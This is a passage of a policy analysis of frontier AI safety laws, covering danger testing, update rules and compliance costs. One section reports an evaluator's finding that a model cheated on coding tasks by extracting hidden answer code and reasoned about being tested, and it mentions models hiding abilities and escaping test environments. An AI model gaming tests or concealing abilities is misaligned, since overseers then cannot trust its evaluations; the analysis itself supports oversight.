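| Screen | Runs automated tasks for each listed danger, with safety filters off | The model solves any of the dangerous tasks |
| Full tests | Has experts draw out the ability, and has people try to use it | The model reaches a capability threshold or comes too close to rule it out |
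| Safeguard tests | Has testers attack the filters and access controls | The developer knows how much danger remains |
| Decision | Releases, restricts or withholds the model, and writes down why | New evidence that undermines the reasons restarts the process |

The screen only has to rule out danger, so it should favor false alarms over misses. A biology screen might give the model 40 problems in planning laboratory work, with five attempts at each. If the model failed all 200 attempts and they were independent, its true success rate on such problems would probably be below 1.5%. Repeated attempts at the same problem aren't fully independent, so the real upper bound is somewhat higher.

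Repeating a test matters because models are inconsistent. A model that solves a problem one time in five will usually fail a single attempt, but it has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on construction-company accounts, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 67% of single attempts but completed only 38% of the tasks in all five attempts. A business wants a model that succeeds every time, but a danger test should count a task as solved if the model succeeds even once, because an attacker can keep trying.

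In the same benchmark, the tasks people finished fastest were the hardest for the models. A screening test therefore can't start with questions that are easy for people and stop when the model gets them wrong.

A developer should screen for each danger separately, because a model that writes working cyberattacks but knows little biology needs full tests only for cyber. Screening will spare the leading companies little testing on their major releases. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High and Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so both would still have needed full cyber tests. Screening will reduce testing for smaller models, routine updates, and dangers that a model is far from posing.

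In the full tests, the developer has to find out the most the model can do, perhaps by giving it more time to think, better tools or extra training on the task. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU Code expects developers to match the skills of likely attackers and to guard against weak testing and deception by the model.

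Test results are uncertain, so the Code also requires a safety margin. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 60% correct on a set of virology questions, and its model gets 52%. The measurement could be four points too low, and users may later find better prompts that add another six. The model could then reach 62%, so the developer should treat the threshold as crossed.

Safeguard tests measure how much danger remains with the protections on. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Blocking the account after three attempts reduces this to about 3%, if the attacker can't open another account. For an open-weight model, the developer should assume that users will remove the safeguards and base the decision on the test results without them.

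The written decision has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues also ask developers to state when that explanation would no longer hold. A developer might write that it considers a model safe because the model can't choose the right DNA fragments for an experiment, and that it will reopen the decision if a later version or an added tool can. This commits the company to a specific trigger for review before it has a new product to sell. The FRONTIER Act only requires a framework to cover how the developer reviews its results before deciding, so the Under Secretary could usefully add written reasons to the minimum requirements.

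### What tests cost

Automated tests can be very cheap. At Anthropic's list prices, a full run of *CFAgentBench*, with five attempts at each of 40 tasks, would cost about $35 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $57 with Claude Opus 4.8. The run uses about ten million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so one with a trillion active parameters would need about 2×10^19 operations. That is one five-millionth of SB 53's compute threshold for a frontier model. A set of danger tests a thousand times larger would use 0.02% of the threshold.

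Tests with longer tasks cost more to run. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests agents by replaying world events, cost about $50 a run with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus. Its researchers tested GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.6 through monthly subscriptions of about $220 each, and they estimate that paying by the token might have cost ten times as much.

Tests that involve outsiders also take longer. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent had to publish an application in Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted it in about 45 minutes for $25. Apple then took ten days to decide, and the agent spent about $975 checking for an answer in that time. A better setup could have avoided most of that cost.

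All of these tests measure ordinary work, so they give only a rough idea of what danger tests cost. The best public example of a full danger test is much more expensive. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people work in a laboratory over eight weeks. Each person attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, which adds up to about 22,600 hours for the whole group. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, their pay would have come to about $450,000, before the cost of the laboratory, materials and staff.

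The cost of testing the best models is also rising quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running the leading model on three standard benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Newer models are larger and use far more tokens per answer. If costs kept rising at these rates, a set of tests that costs $10,000 today would cost $90,000 in two years at the low rate and more than $3 million at the high one.

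Over the same period, the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Testing a model that only matches an older one therefore gets cheaper, while testing at the frontier gets more expensive. This favors a tiered rule, since cheap screens would be enough for most models and the companies with the largest budgets would run the expensive tests.

The range is rough because it is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, and the data end in November 2025. The benchmarks covered science questions, mathematics and software, not weapons. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks, stayed about level, although some models cost thousands of dollars to test. Still, the trend is a good reason not to require a fixed number of attempts by law. Once a model has clearly crossed a threshold, the developer should be able to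 stop and spend the rest of the money on testing safeguards.

### When testing is due

Some testing should happen well before release because models can do harm during internal use. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives requires a large developer's framework to cover how the developer decides whether to use a model internally, as well as whether to deploy it. But the bill sets no date for testing before internal use, and developers normally have to submit confidential summaries of internal risks only every three months, as under SB 53. A developer could use a model internally for most of that time before the government received anything about it.

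The EU Code has developers choose and justify trigger points for light tests. The trigger points may depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, or the number of people with access. A statute could require a light test before a model gets tools or an internet connection, and another before anyone outside a small test team uses it. These tests would have to run in isolation, since models have broken out of test environments.

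Full tests are due before release, but they can delay it by less time than they take to run. If the tests take four weeks, the developer can run them on a nearly finished version and repeat only the screen on the final one. If the scores match, the full results still apply. Samwald and colleagues allow this in principle, because developers need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that remain appropriate. The Code also lets a company deliver its full report up to 15 business days late if the company sends an interim report containing its reasons and the EU's AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith.

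### Which updates need new tests

The FRONTIER Act requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a model with a substantial modification. It defines this as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, such as a new fine-tuning capability, the release of model weights, or a new feature.

The definition is partly circular because it makes a developer report after a change that requires an assessment without specifying which changes require one. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue criteria, and each large developer would also have to describe in its framework how it decides which changes qualify.

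A bigger problem is that the definition covers changes in deployment, but further training can make a model more dangerous even if the developer still sells it through the same website, at the same price and with the same features. The bill would still require a report if the retrained model counted as new, but it doesn't define "new". Elsewhere, in defining a frontier model, the bill treats fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as substantial modifications. Adding "or in its capabilities" after "deployed" would remove the conflict between the two definitions.

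The EU Code instead asks whether the developer's reasons for accepting the risk still hold. The table applies both tests to some common changes.

| Change | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU Code (voluntary code under a law) |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a translation error | No | No |
| Letting the model run code on the internet | Probably, as a new feature | Yes, if it materially changes what the model can do |
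| Publishing the weights | Yes, if it makes an assessment necessary | Probably, because users can remove the safeguards |
| More training, same product | Unclear | Yes, if abilities change materially |
| Ten times more computing per answer | Unclear | Yes, if abilities change materially |
| A much better test becomes available | No | Yes, if it undermines the earlier assessment |

The Code's approach covers more of the real dangers, but it depends more on the developer's judgment. The Code therefore also requires a company to update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing about the model has changed, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

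That last exception saves the most work for a company with many related models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer shows that two models are similar by comparing their benchmark scores and other characteristics, such as architecture. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that a model proven to be comparably safe also does not need outside evaluators. The developer must still assess the model before release, but it can reuse any earlier work that is still valid.

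The exception favors established companies, because a developer can usually get the necessary information only about its own models. A newcomer with a modest first model has nothing to compare it with and has to pay for outside evaluation. A regulator could reduce this disadvantage by fully testing a few open-weight models and publishing the results as reference points.

Small changes can also add up. If each of six updates raises a model's score on a cyber test by 5%, no single update looks important, but the final score is 34% higher. Developers should therefore compare each update with the last version that went through full tests, not with the previous update.

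### One developer's year

The invented developer in this example releases one major model and six updates a year. Each set of full tests costs $400,000 and takes four weeks, while a screen costs $2,000 and takes a day.

| Month | Change | Full tests if every version needs them | Full tests under a substantial-change rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | New model | 1 | 1 |
| March | Faster answers | 1 | 0 |
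| April | Better French and German | 1 | 0 |
| June | New voices for spoken answers | 1 | 0 |
| July | Agent can run code on the internet | 1 | 1 |
| September | Fewer crashes | 1 | 0 |
| November | Better spreadsheets | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 7 | 2 |

If every version needs full tests, the testing costs the developer $2.8 million and takes 28 weeks. Under the substantial-change rule, full tests cost $800,000 and take eight weeks, and seven screens cost another $14,000. The screens are necessary because the developer expects the other five updates to be harmless but doesn't know that they are. If the November update raised the cyber score, that version would also need full tests, bringing the number of fully tested versions to three.

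The extra $2 million might still be worth spending. If each of the five smaller updates has a 2% chance of hiding a dangerous new ability, and the screen detects 90% of these abilities while full tests detect 95%, the chance of missing one during the year is about 1% with screens and 0.5% with full tests. Full tests on every update would then save more than they cost only if more than 40% of the missed abilities led to a catastrophe costing $1 billion. For a pandemic costing $50 billion, the threshold is less than 1%.

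So people who expect only moderate disasters should prefer the substantial-change rule, while those who worry about the worst pandemics have a reasonable case for testing more. But if the developer could improve its screen until it also detected 95%, full tests on the smaller updates would add nothing. Improving the screen would probably be a better use of the money than five more sets of full tests.

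### What the biology trial can tell a regulator

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public attempt to measure whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work related to making viruses. From June to August 2025, 77 participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. Another 76 could use the internet but no AI models. Both groups worked with a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to work out which materials to request.

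The study mainly measured how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have almost erased the difference, so the result doesn't show that AI made people worse at these tasks.

The trial also doesn't show that AI was useless. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to succeed, but fewer did, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Of the participants with AI models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though chance could explain the gap. The participants with AI models were also ahead at 21 of 22 monitored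 steps.

After the trial, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

The models used in the trial did very well on written biology tests, but most beginners who used them could not complete the practical work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A high score on a written test is therefore a reason to run fuller tests, but on its own it is weak evidence that an amateur could make a weapon.

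The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026, which are more than a year newer. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models while the trial was still running, and the paper appeared almost eight months after the trial began. A trial this long can't be the basis for deciding whether a company may release a model next month. Hong and colleagues caution against treating its result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, better training or connected laboratory tools could change it.

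The trial also covered only beginners working alone. A trained biologist might get more from the same model, because experts can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions. But the participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project.

A developer could use the trial to interpret cheaper tests of newer models. Participants struggled with DNA assembly partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. If a new model gets those details right, the trial's reassuring result no longer applies to it, and the developer should run a new study with people. If it still gets them wrong, the result remains somewhat relevant.

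### Why a statute should not fix a test or a score

A numerical trigger looks simple and hard to evade. A law could, for example, require government approval for any model that can complete software tasks lasting 24 hours. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a measure of this kind called the 50% time horizon. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time.

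In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
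| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The imagined law wouldn't apply at 11.3 hours but would apply at 71 or 270. Writing METR's usual method into the statute would not settle whether the law applies, because the method's 95% range includes 24 hours. The method also counts breaking into the test as a failure, even though that ability could matter for safety, since a model that has it might be able to break into other systems.

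METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. A regulator could review a judgment like this, but if a statute set a fixed number, the regulator would have to choose one of three unreliable figures. But the judgment depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

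Models can also recognize that they are being tested. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that knows it is being tested might hide a dangerous ability and be cleared because of its low score. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might only have learned to avoid detection. Such models would still meet a legal pass mark for good behaviour.

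Benchmarks go out of date quickly as well. Anthropic reported that the best score on the hardest section of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 38.8% in November 2023 to 77.3% in September 2024, close to the 81.2% that human experts score. On SWE-bench, which uses real programming problems, scores rose from about 2% to 49% in a year. If a legislature had set a threshold of 50% on GPQA in late 2023, leading models would have passed it by the following June, and the threshold would no longer have separated the most capable models from the rest. If a rule names a test, developers also know what to train for, so the score can rise without much change in the underlying ability.

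The main objection to leaving tests out of the statute is that developers will choose easy ones. A law can limit this without naming a test, for example by requiring each developer to show that its screen works on an older model known to have the dangerous ability. If the screen clears that model, the developer can't rely on it. The EU Code requires companies to describe how they ran and scored their tests and to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. This would help officials notice when the questions were too easy.

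The statute could name the dangers, set the times when testing is due and require written reasons. The regulator could keep a separate list of acceptable tests and remove each test after a year unless it had confirmed that the test still distinguished dangerous models from safe ones. Developers would have a clear way to comply, and outdated tests would come off the list without a vote in the legislature.

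## Estimating the cost of compliance and reducing it

A developer complying with a safety law pays for tests, staff to write documents and auditors to check them, and it loses sales if a release has to wait. To estimate the total yearly cost, a legislator can list every duty, multiply the hours each one takes by the hourly cost of staff and by the number of times a year it falls due, and add the results to the cost of outside fees, tests and delay.

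### A worked estimate

An estimate of the hourly cost of labor can start from official wage data. *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a study of SB 1047 by the consultancy Encina Advisors, gives an average annual wage of $215,968 in the California research industry that includes OpenAI and Anthropic. That is about $104 an hour over a 2,080-hour working year. Benefits, equipment and management might bring the cost to $150 an hour.

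The hypothetical developer from the testing example releases one major model and six updates a year, and one of the updates needs full tests. Suppose it also earns $600 million a year and spends $400 million on AI, so it would count as large, but not very large, under the FRONTIER Act. All the hours below are assumptions.

| Duty in the FRONTIER Act (bill) | One-off hours | Hours each time | Times a year | Yearly hours |
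|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 2,000 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Transparency report | 200 | 150 | 2 | 300 |
| Summary of risks from internal use | 100 | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Staff time for the compliance audit | 0 | 800 | 1 | 800 |
| Incident reports | 300 | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Registration | 20 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Redacting published documents | 0 | 25 | 4 | 100 |
| Total | 2,620 | | | 2,000 |

The yearly work would occupy about one full-time employee and cost $300,000. Tests would add $814,000, as in the earlier example, and an audit would add an assumed $500,000, for a total of about $1.6 million a year. Setup would cost another $393,000, bringing the first year to about $2 million. Paperwork accounts for less than a fifth of the yearly cost, and tests for about half.

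Staff at frontier companies often earn far more than the industry average. At $600 an hour, the paperwork would cost $1.2 million a year, bringing the total to about $2.5 million.

The estimate also leaves out security, because the bill lets developers choose how well to protect their model weights. Hiring ten more security engineers at $150 an hour would cost the company $3 million a year, more than all the other costs combined. Legislators estimating the cost of a safety law should therefore ask about security before the length of the reports.

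Delay can cost even more. If a new model raises the developer's revenue by a fifth, each week of waiting costs $2.3 million in sales. The loss in profit might be half that, because some customers will just buy later and the company saves the cost of serving them in the meantime. For a company earning $30 billion a year, a week's delay would cost $115 million in sales. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives lets a developer publish its transparency report at the same time as the model, so the report need not delay the release, but a slow test or an unfinished legal review could.

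Delaying training is also expensive because developers pay for chips they aren't using. SB 1047 would have required developers to put safety protocols, security and a shutdown capability in place before they began to train a covered model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If this delayed training, a company renting 20,000 chips at an assumed $2 an hour each would have paid $960,000 for each idle day. SB 53's main duties apply at deployment, which avoids that cost but gives up protection during training.

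### New costs and existing ones

A law adds only the costs that a developer would not have paid without it. Suppose the invented developer already tests its models, publishes a system card for each and maintains a safety framework. The law would then add $710,000 a year instead of $1.6 million, to cover the audit, quarterly summaries, incident reports, registration and redactions. Without the audit, it would add $90,000 a year.

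Supporters of SB 53 relied on this argument. In a letter reproduced in the California Senate's floor analysis, the Secure AI Project and its allies called the duties on large companies "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The Secure AI Project co-sponsored the bill, so it had an incentive to describe the burden as small. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives some independent support. It found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

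Anthropic reported in 2024 that by following its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had already done much of the work needed to meet its other voluntary commitments, including those to the White House. But it had to speed up hiring for its security and testing teams, among others, to have a reasonable chance of meeting the policy's requirements. A company without such a policy would have to pay for much of this work and hiring after a law passed, so the law would add more to its costs than to Anthropic's.

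An official who leaves out the cost of a test because the developer would have run it anyway must also leave out the safety benefit. If the law keeps a company from dropping the test in a bad year, the safety the test provides that year is a benefit of the law, and the money the company would have saved is a cost.

Some spending also pays for itself. Anthropic says that its safety research has had unexpected benefits for AI science generally and that better security protects a company's trade secrets, but it gives no figures. If a theft would cost a company $300 million in lost sales, cutting the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point would be worth $3 million a year, enough to pay the ten security engineers.

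### The published estimates

Governments and lobbyists have published several figures, but most of them don't measure what a frontier developer would spend.

In a rule proposed in the Federal Register (2024), the U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that reporting on advanced models and large computing clusters would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. The rule would have covered anyone in the United States who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. The bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies met those thresholds. The rule was based on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

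The bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours a year comes to 333 hours for each of 15 companies, or 83 hours a quarter. At an assumed $150 an hour, each company would pay $50,000 a year and the whole industry $750,000. If there were only five companies, each would spend 1,000 hours and $150,000. The bureau gave neither a wage nor a breakdown of the hours. It had a reason to keep the figure low because it wanted to issue the rule, but it had also surveyed the companies in January 2024 and had some idea of how long they took to answer.

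The 5,000 hours cover reporting only. The bureau would have asked companies for safety test results and a description of their security measures, but it would not have required them to run tests or adopt security measures, so the estimate can't be used for a law that does. The estimate is also uncertain because the bureau had not written most of its questions, and a single vague question about security could take a company as long to answer as the rest of the form. Each quarter, a company would have sent a short notice, received questions, and had 30 days to answer them. It would then have had 14 days to complete any unfinished answers and seven days to clarify any unclear ones.

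ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objected in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that the reports could burden open-source projects disproportionately because they don't fit traditional models of ownership. The bureau planned to ask who owned and possessed a model's weights. A project with a million downloads couldn't answer that, though a company that keeps its weights on its own servers easily could. The objection is sound, and a drafter could meet it by letting developers state that their weights are public.

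The official cost estimates for SB 53 cover the state's own costs. The Assembly Appropriations Committee reported in August 2025 that the California Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards on eight staff and outside consultants. Another agency expected to spend $2.5 million on planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill also proposed. CalCompute is unrelated to catastrophic risk but accounts for more than two-thirds of the combined first-year cost of $3.6 million.

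The Department of Justice estimate was also out of date by the time the bill passed. It was based on the July version, which required developers to report incidents to the attorney general and, from 2030, to hire auditors. The September amendments moved incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services and dropped the audit requirement, but the Senate's analysis of the final bill repeated the July figures. An agency that must ask the legislature for money also has a reason to estimate high. The committee did not estimate what developers would spend.

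A regulator that makes decisions costs far more to run than one that receives reports. In January 2026, the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) assessed a proposed ballot initiative to create an AI Safety Commission. The commission would review companies' protection plans, issue yearly certificates and sometimes delay increases in a system's capability. The office expected it to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, at least five times what the Department of Justice had asked for under SB 53. It said the cost would depend on how many companies the commission regulated and how it used its powers.

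The industry's best-known document on SB 1047, an August 2024 study by Encina Advisors, contains no estimate of compliance costs. Encina wrote it for a website of the California Chamber of Commerce, which labeled the bill a "job killer". Encina concluded that substantial portions of California's AI industry would close or leave the state. It acknowledged that the loss is difficult to quantify, then gave figures for what California could lose, including $1.86 billion a year in income tax from one industry.

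That industry is research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences. It had 111,259 employees at 3,496 establishments, but SB 1047 would have covered only developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. The study offers no evidence on how many of those employees worked for such developers, or how many companies would move. It also reports that capital gains taxes rose from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years and gives the increase as 32%, but the correct figure is 132%. It makes a better point, quoting the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that it is unclear whether the $100 million should include researchers' salaries, data and failed training runs. A company that can't tell whether a law covers it has to pay lawyers to find out, even if it turns out not to be covered.

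The most common European figures are for a different kind of product, high-risk systems such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that a company would spend about €6,000 to €7,000 to bring an average high-risk system worth €170,000 into compliance, and another €3,000 to €7,500 to have it verified. The same year, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, claimed that the act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years.

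Neither figure applies to frontier models, because the 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models and legislators added those later. The Commission's figure would suggest that complying costs a frontier developer almost nothing, while the think tank's would attribute the cost of duties on thousands of ordinary products to a handful of developers. The percentages don't transfer either. Verification and compliance could together cost €14,500, or 8.5% of the price of a €170,000 system, but a report on a model that cost $500 million to train doesn't take a thousand times longer to write than a report on one that cost $500,000. An analyst could better estimate the cost of complying with the EU's Code of Practice by repeating the table above with the Code's own duties, such as model reports and six-monthly updates.

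The Congressional Budget Office may still estimate the cost of the FRONTIER Act. It normally estimates a bill's costs, including those to private companies, after a full committee approves the bill, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent this one to two committees the day it was introduced. Members could ask now for the hours and wages each duty would require, to see how much removing that duty would save.

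### Fixed costs and smaller companies

Writing a safety framework takes a small company nearly as long as it takes a large one, so costs like this one take up a larger share of a small company's budget. The table uses an assumed cost of $5 million a year for complying as a large developer, which would cover the invented developer's $1.6 million and its ten security engineers. The assumed cost is $20 million for a very large developer, which would also have to pay a licensed private body for regular assessments.

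| Company | AI spending a year | Assumed compliance cost | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer | $50 million | $5 million | 10% |
| At the FRONTIER Act's "large" line | $333 million | $5 million | 1.5% |
| At its "very large" line | $3.3 billion | $20 million | 0.6% |
| Invented giant from the coverage example | $20 billion | $20 million | 0.1% |

If compliance costs took 10% of the budget of a developer spending $50 million a year, it might have to dismiss a tenth of its researchers, while a giant developer would barely notice its own compliance costs. Opponents of AI rules are right that a law treating the two alike would protect the giant from competition.

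But the small developer would not have to pay this under the FRONTIER Act, because it spends $150 million over three years, far below the $1 billion threshold. At the compute price in the earlier examples, training a model with 10^26 operations would cost $120 million, so the company could barely afford to become a frontier developer. If it did, it would have to file transparency and incident reports, but it would not need a framework or an audit. By the table's estimates, those reports would take 380 hours and cost $57,000 a year, or about 0.1% of its annual spending. The 10% figure is therefore an argument for keeping the $1 billion threshold, and supporters of the bill could cite it as easily as opponents.

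A company that crosses the threshold still has to take on the whole $5 million programme at once. Drafters could spread the cost by requiring the audit a year after the framework.

Government fees can add to the problem. The bill requires the Under Secretary of Commerce to charge large developers enough to cover the cost of registration, but doesn't specify how to divide that cost among them. If registration cost the government $3 million a year and ten companies split it equally, each would pay $300,000, whether it spent $400 million on AI or $20 billion. The California initiative would charge most companies up to 0.5% of their California revenue each year. A drafter who dislikes the initiative could still borrow its method of basing fees on revenue.

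### When the rules pay for themselves

Rules pay for themselves if the expected loss they prevent each year is at least as large as their yearly cost. To break even, they must reduce the yearly probability of a loss by their yearly cost divided by the size of that loss. For example, if four very large developers each pay $20 million a year and four large ones each pay $5 million, the total yearly cost is $100 million.

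| Size of the loss | Necessary cut in its yearly chance |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 percentage points |
| $10 billion | 1 percentage point |
| $100 billion | 0.1 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.01 percentage points |

If the only danger were a $1 billion cyberattack, the rules would have to prevent one every ten years, which seems a lot to expect from reports and audits. If the danger were a $100 billion pandemic, preventing one every thousand years would be enough. At an assumed value of $13 million per life, close to what U.S. agencies use, a pandemic that killed 10,000 people would cost $130 billion, not counting economic damage.

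Real rules would reduce several dangers at once. Cutting the chance of a $1 billion loss by one percentage point is worth $10 million a year. Cutting the chance of a $100 billion loss by 0.05 points is worth $50 million, and of a $1 trillion loss by 0.004 points, $40 million. Together these would cover the $100 million cost.

Much of the disagreement between supporters and opponents of the rules comes from their different estimates of how likely a disaster is. Someone who thinks the yearly chance of a $100 billion AI disaster is 0.05% must conclude that even eliminating that risk wouldn't justify the rules' cost. Someone who puts the chance at 1% would find the cost justified if the rules prevented just one in ten such disasters.

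The rest comes from how well the rules work. Suppose one expert thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year and the rules would cut it by a fifth, which makes the rules worth $200 million a year. A second expert thinks the chance is 0.2% and the rules would cut it by a tenth, which makes them worth $20 million a year. The experts differ by a factor of five on the chance and a factor of two on the reduction, and as a result they reach opposite decisions about the rules.

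Neither number is easy to measure. No AI incident has yet met the legal threshold for a catastrophe, so nobody can count past cases as an insurer would. Tests show what a model can do, but not how many people will try to misuse it. If a law did prevent an attack, there would usually be no evidence that it had.

Critics also object that a large enough imagined loss can justify any rule. For a loss of $100 trillion, about a year of the world's output, the $100 million programme would have to cut the yearly chance of that loss by only one in a million, and nobody can show that it would not. This is a strong objection to using the calculation alone to defend an expensive rule, but it matters less when legislators are comparing duties. If two duties reduce the same risk equally and one costs half as much, the cheaper one is better whether the risk is 1% or 0.001%.

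Even a careful developer that weighed the $100 million only against its own losses would spend less than the public would want, because most of the damage from a pandemic would fall on people who aren't its customers.

### Cutting cost without cutting protection

The simplest way to reduce the cost is to let one document satisfy several duties, as SB 53 does with system cards. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no such provision. A system card with all the necessary facts would probably count as a transparency report, but a cautious lawyer might advise writing a separate one. If reusing the card cut the work on each report from 150 hours to 50, the hypothetical developer would save $30,000 a year without readers losing any information.

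Standard templates save time too. The law firm Nelson Mullins advises companies to prepare their own for transparency reports and for submissions to the state. An official template would spare each company that work and let readers compare models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary "may" set formats. Changing this to "shall", with a deadline some months before the first reports are due, would prevent companies from designing their own formats and then having to start again. The template should still leave space for developers to explain their tests in their own words, because tick-boxes alone would not show whether a test was weak or strong.

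Commerce's 2024 proposal would also have let a company with nothing new to report send a short statement saying so, and stop sending even those after seven such quarters. If the invented developer could replace two of the four summaries of internal risks it writes each year with signed statements that took five hours each, it would save 190 hours, or $28,500. An executive who signs a false statement should face the same penalty as for a false report.

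Reporting only twice a year would save about as much, but it would let a new danger go unreported for six months instead of three. Changing the schedule is easier under SB 53, which lets a large developer in California choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state, than under the federal bill, which requires the Under Secretary's agreement.

A deadline longer than the FRONTIER Act's 90 days would help companies that have just grown large enough for the heavier duties. The one-off work in the table would occupy five people full-time for 90 days, and a company without those people would have to pay outside lawyers. With 180 days, two or three people could do it, but the public would wait three more months for the framework. The extra time also matters less because the bill measures revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, so a company can tell in advance that it is approaching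 the threshold and start early.

Redaction rules protect companies from losing trade secrets, a cost that the table leaves out, but they also create work. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that redacts a document must describe and justify what it removed, keep the original for five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The developer could avoid much of this work by putting sensitive details in a separate confidential annex from the start, since its lawyers would not have to search every page. The Under Secretary could help by publishing a short list of acceptable reasons for redaction.

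The bill should clarify which version of an audit report developers must send to the Under Secretary. Its section on audits requires a redacted copy, but its section on redactions requires an unredacted copy of anything developers redact and publish, which includes the audit report. A company would have to pay a lawyer to decide which version to send, and the government might receive both.

Legislators could remove some duties. When a privately held developer registers, the bill requires it to name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company or has done so in the past five years. Knowing the current owners might matter if a foreign government were buying influence over a developer. But tracing investors who sold their shares four years ago does little to prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic, and a start-up that has raised money several times may have a long list. If legislators want a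 rule that aims only at catastrophic risks, they should either explain this requirement or drop it.

All these savings are small. Cutting the invented developer's yearly paperwork by half would save $150,000, less than a tenth of its total compliance cost. To cut the burden substantially, a drafter has to look at tests, security and delay, where the savings are larger but cuts can more easily reduce protection.

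### Changes that only move the cost

Funding oversight through company fees instead of taxes shifts the cost from the public to developers without reducing the total. This may be justified because developers create the risk, but a legislature should not describe it as a saving. Nor should it claim a saving if government testers take over work from developers, since that shifts the cost back to the public.

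A law can also give an agency work without funding it. California's Department of Justice told the legislature that it could do its work under SB 53 only with new funding. If a state requires reports but does not pay anyone to read them, companies bear nearly the full cost of compliance while the public gets little of the protection.

Vague wording moves compliance work from engineers to lawyers. Replacing a detailed security standard with "reasonable security" makes a statute shorter, but every company then has to decide what is reasonable and keep evidence to support its decision. This is hardest for the smallest companies, because they are the least likely to have lawyers who know the subject.

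Abolishing a public report might leave a developer with more paperwork, because customers may request the same information individually. If 200 banks and hospitals each sent a questionnaire about how the developer tests its model, and each questionnaire took ten hours to answer, the developer would spend 2,000 hours on them, as much as on all its yearly duties in the table. A single public report could replace many of these questionnaires.

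### Whether compliance takes staff away from safety

Some critics worry less about the money companies spend on compliance than about the time it takes from researchers. Few researchers know how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and filling out government forms leaves them less time for testing. If the law takes enough of their time, it could make models less safe.

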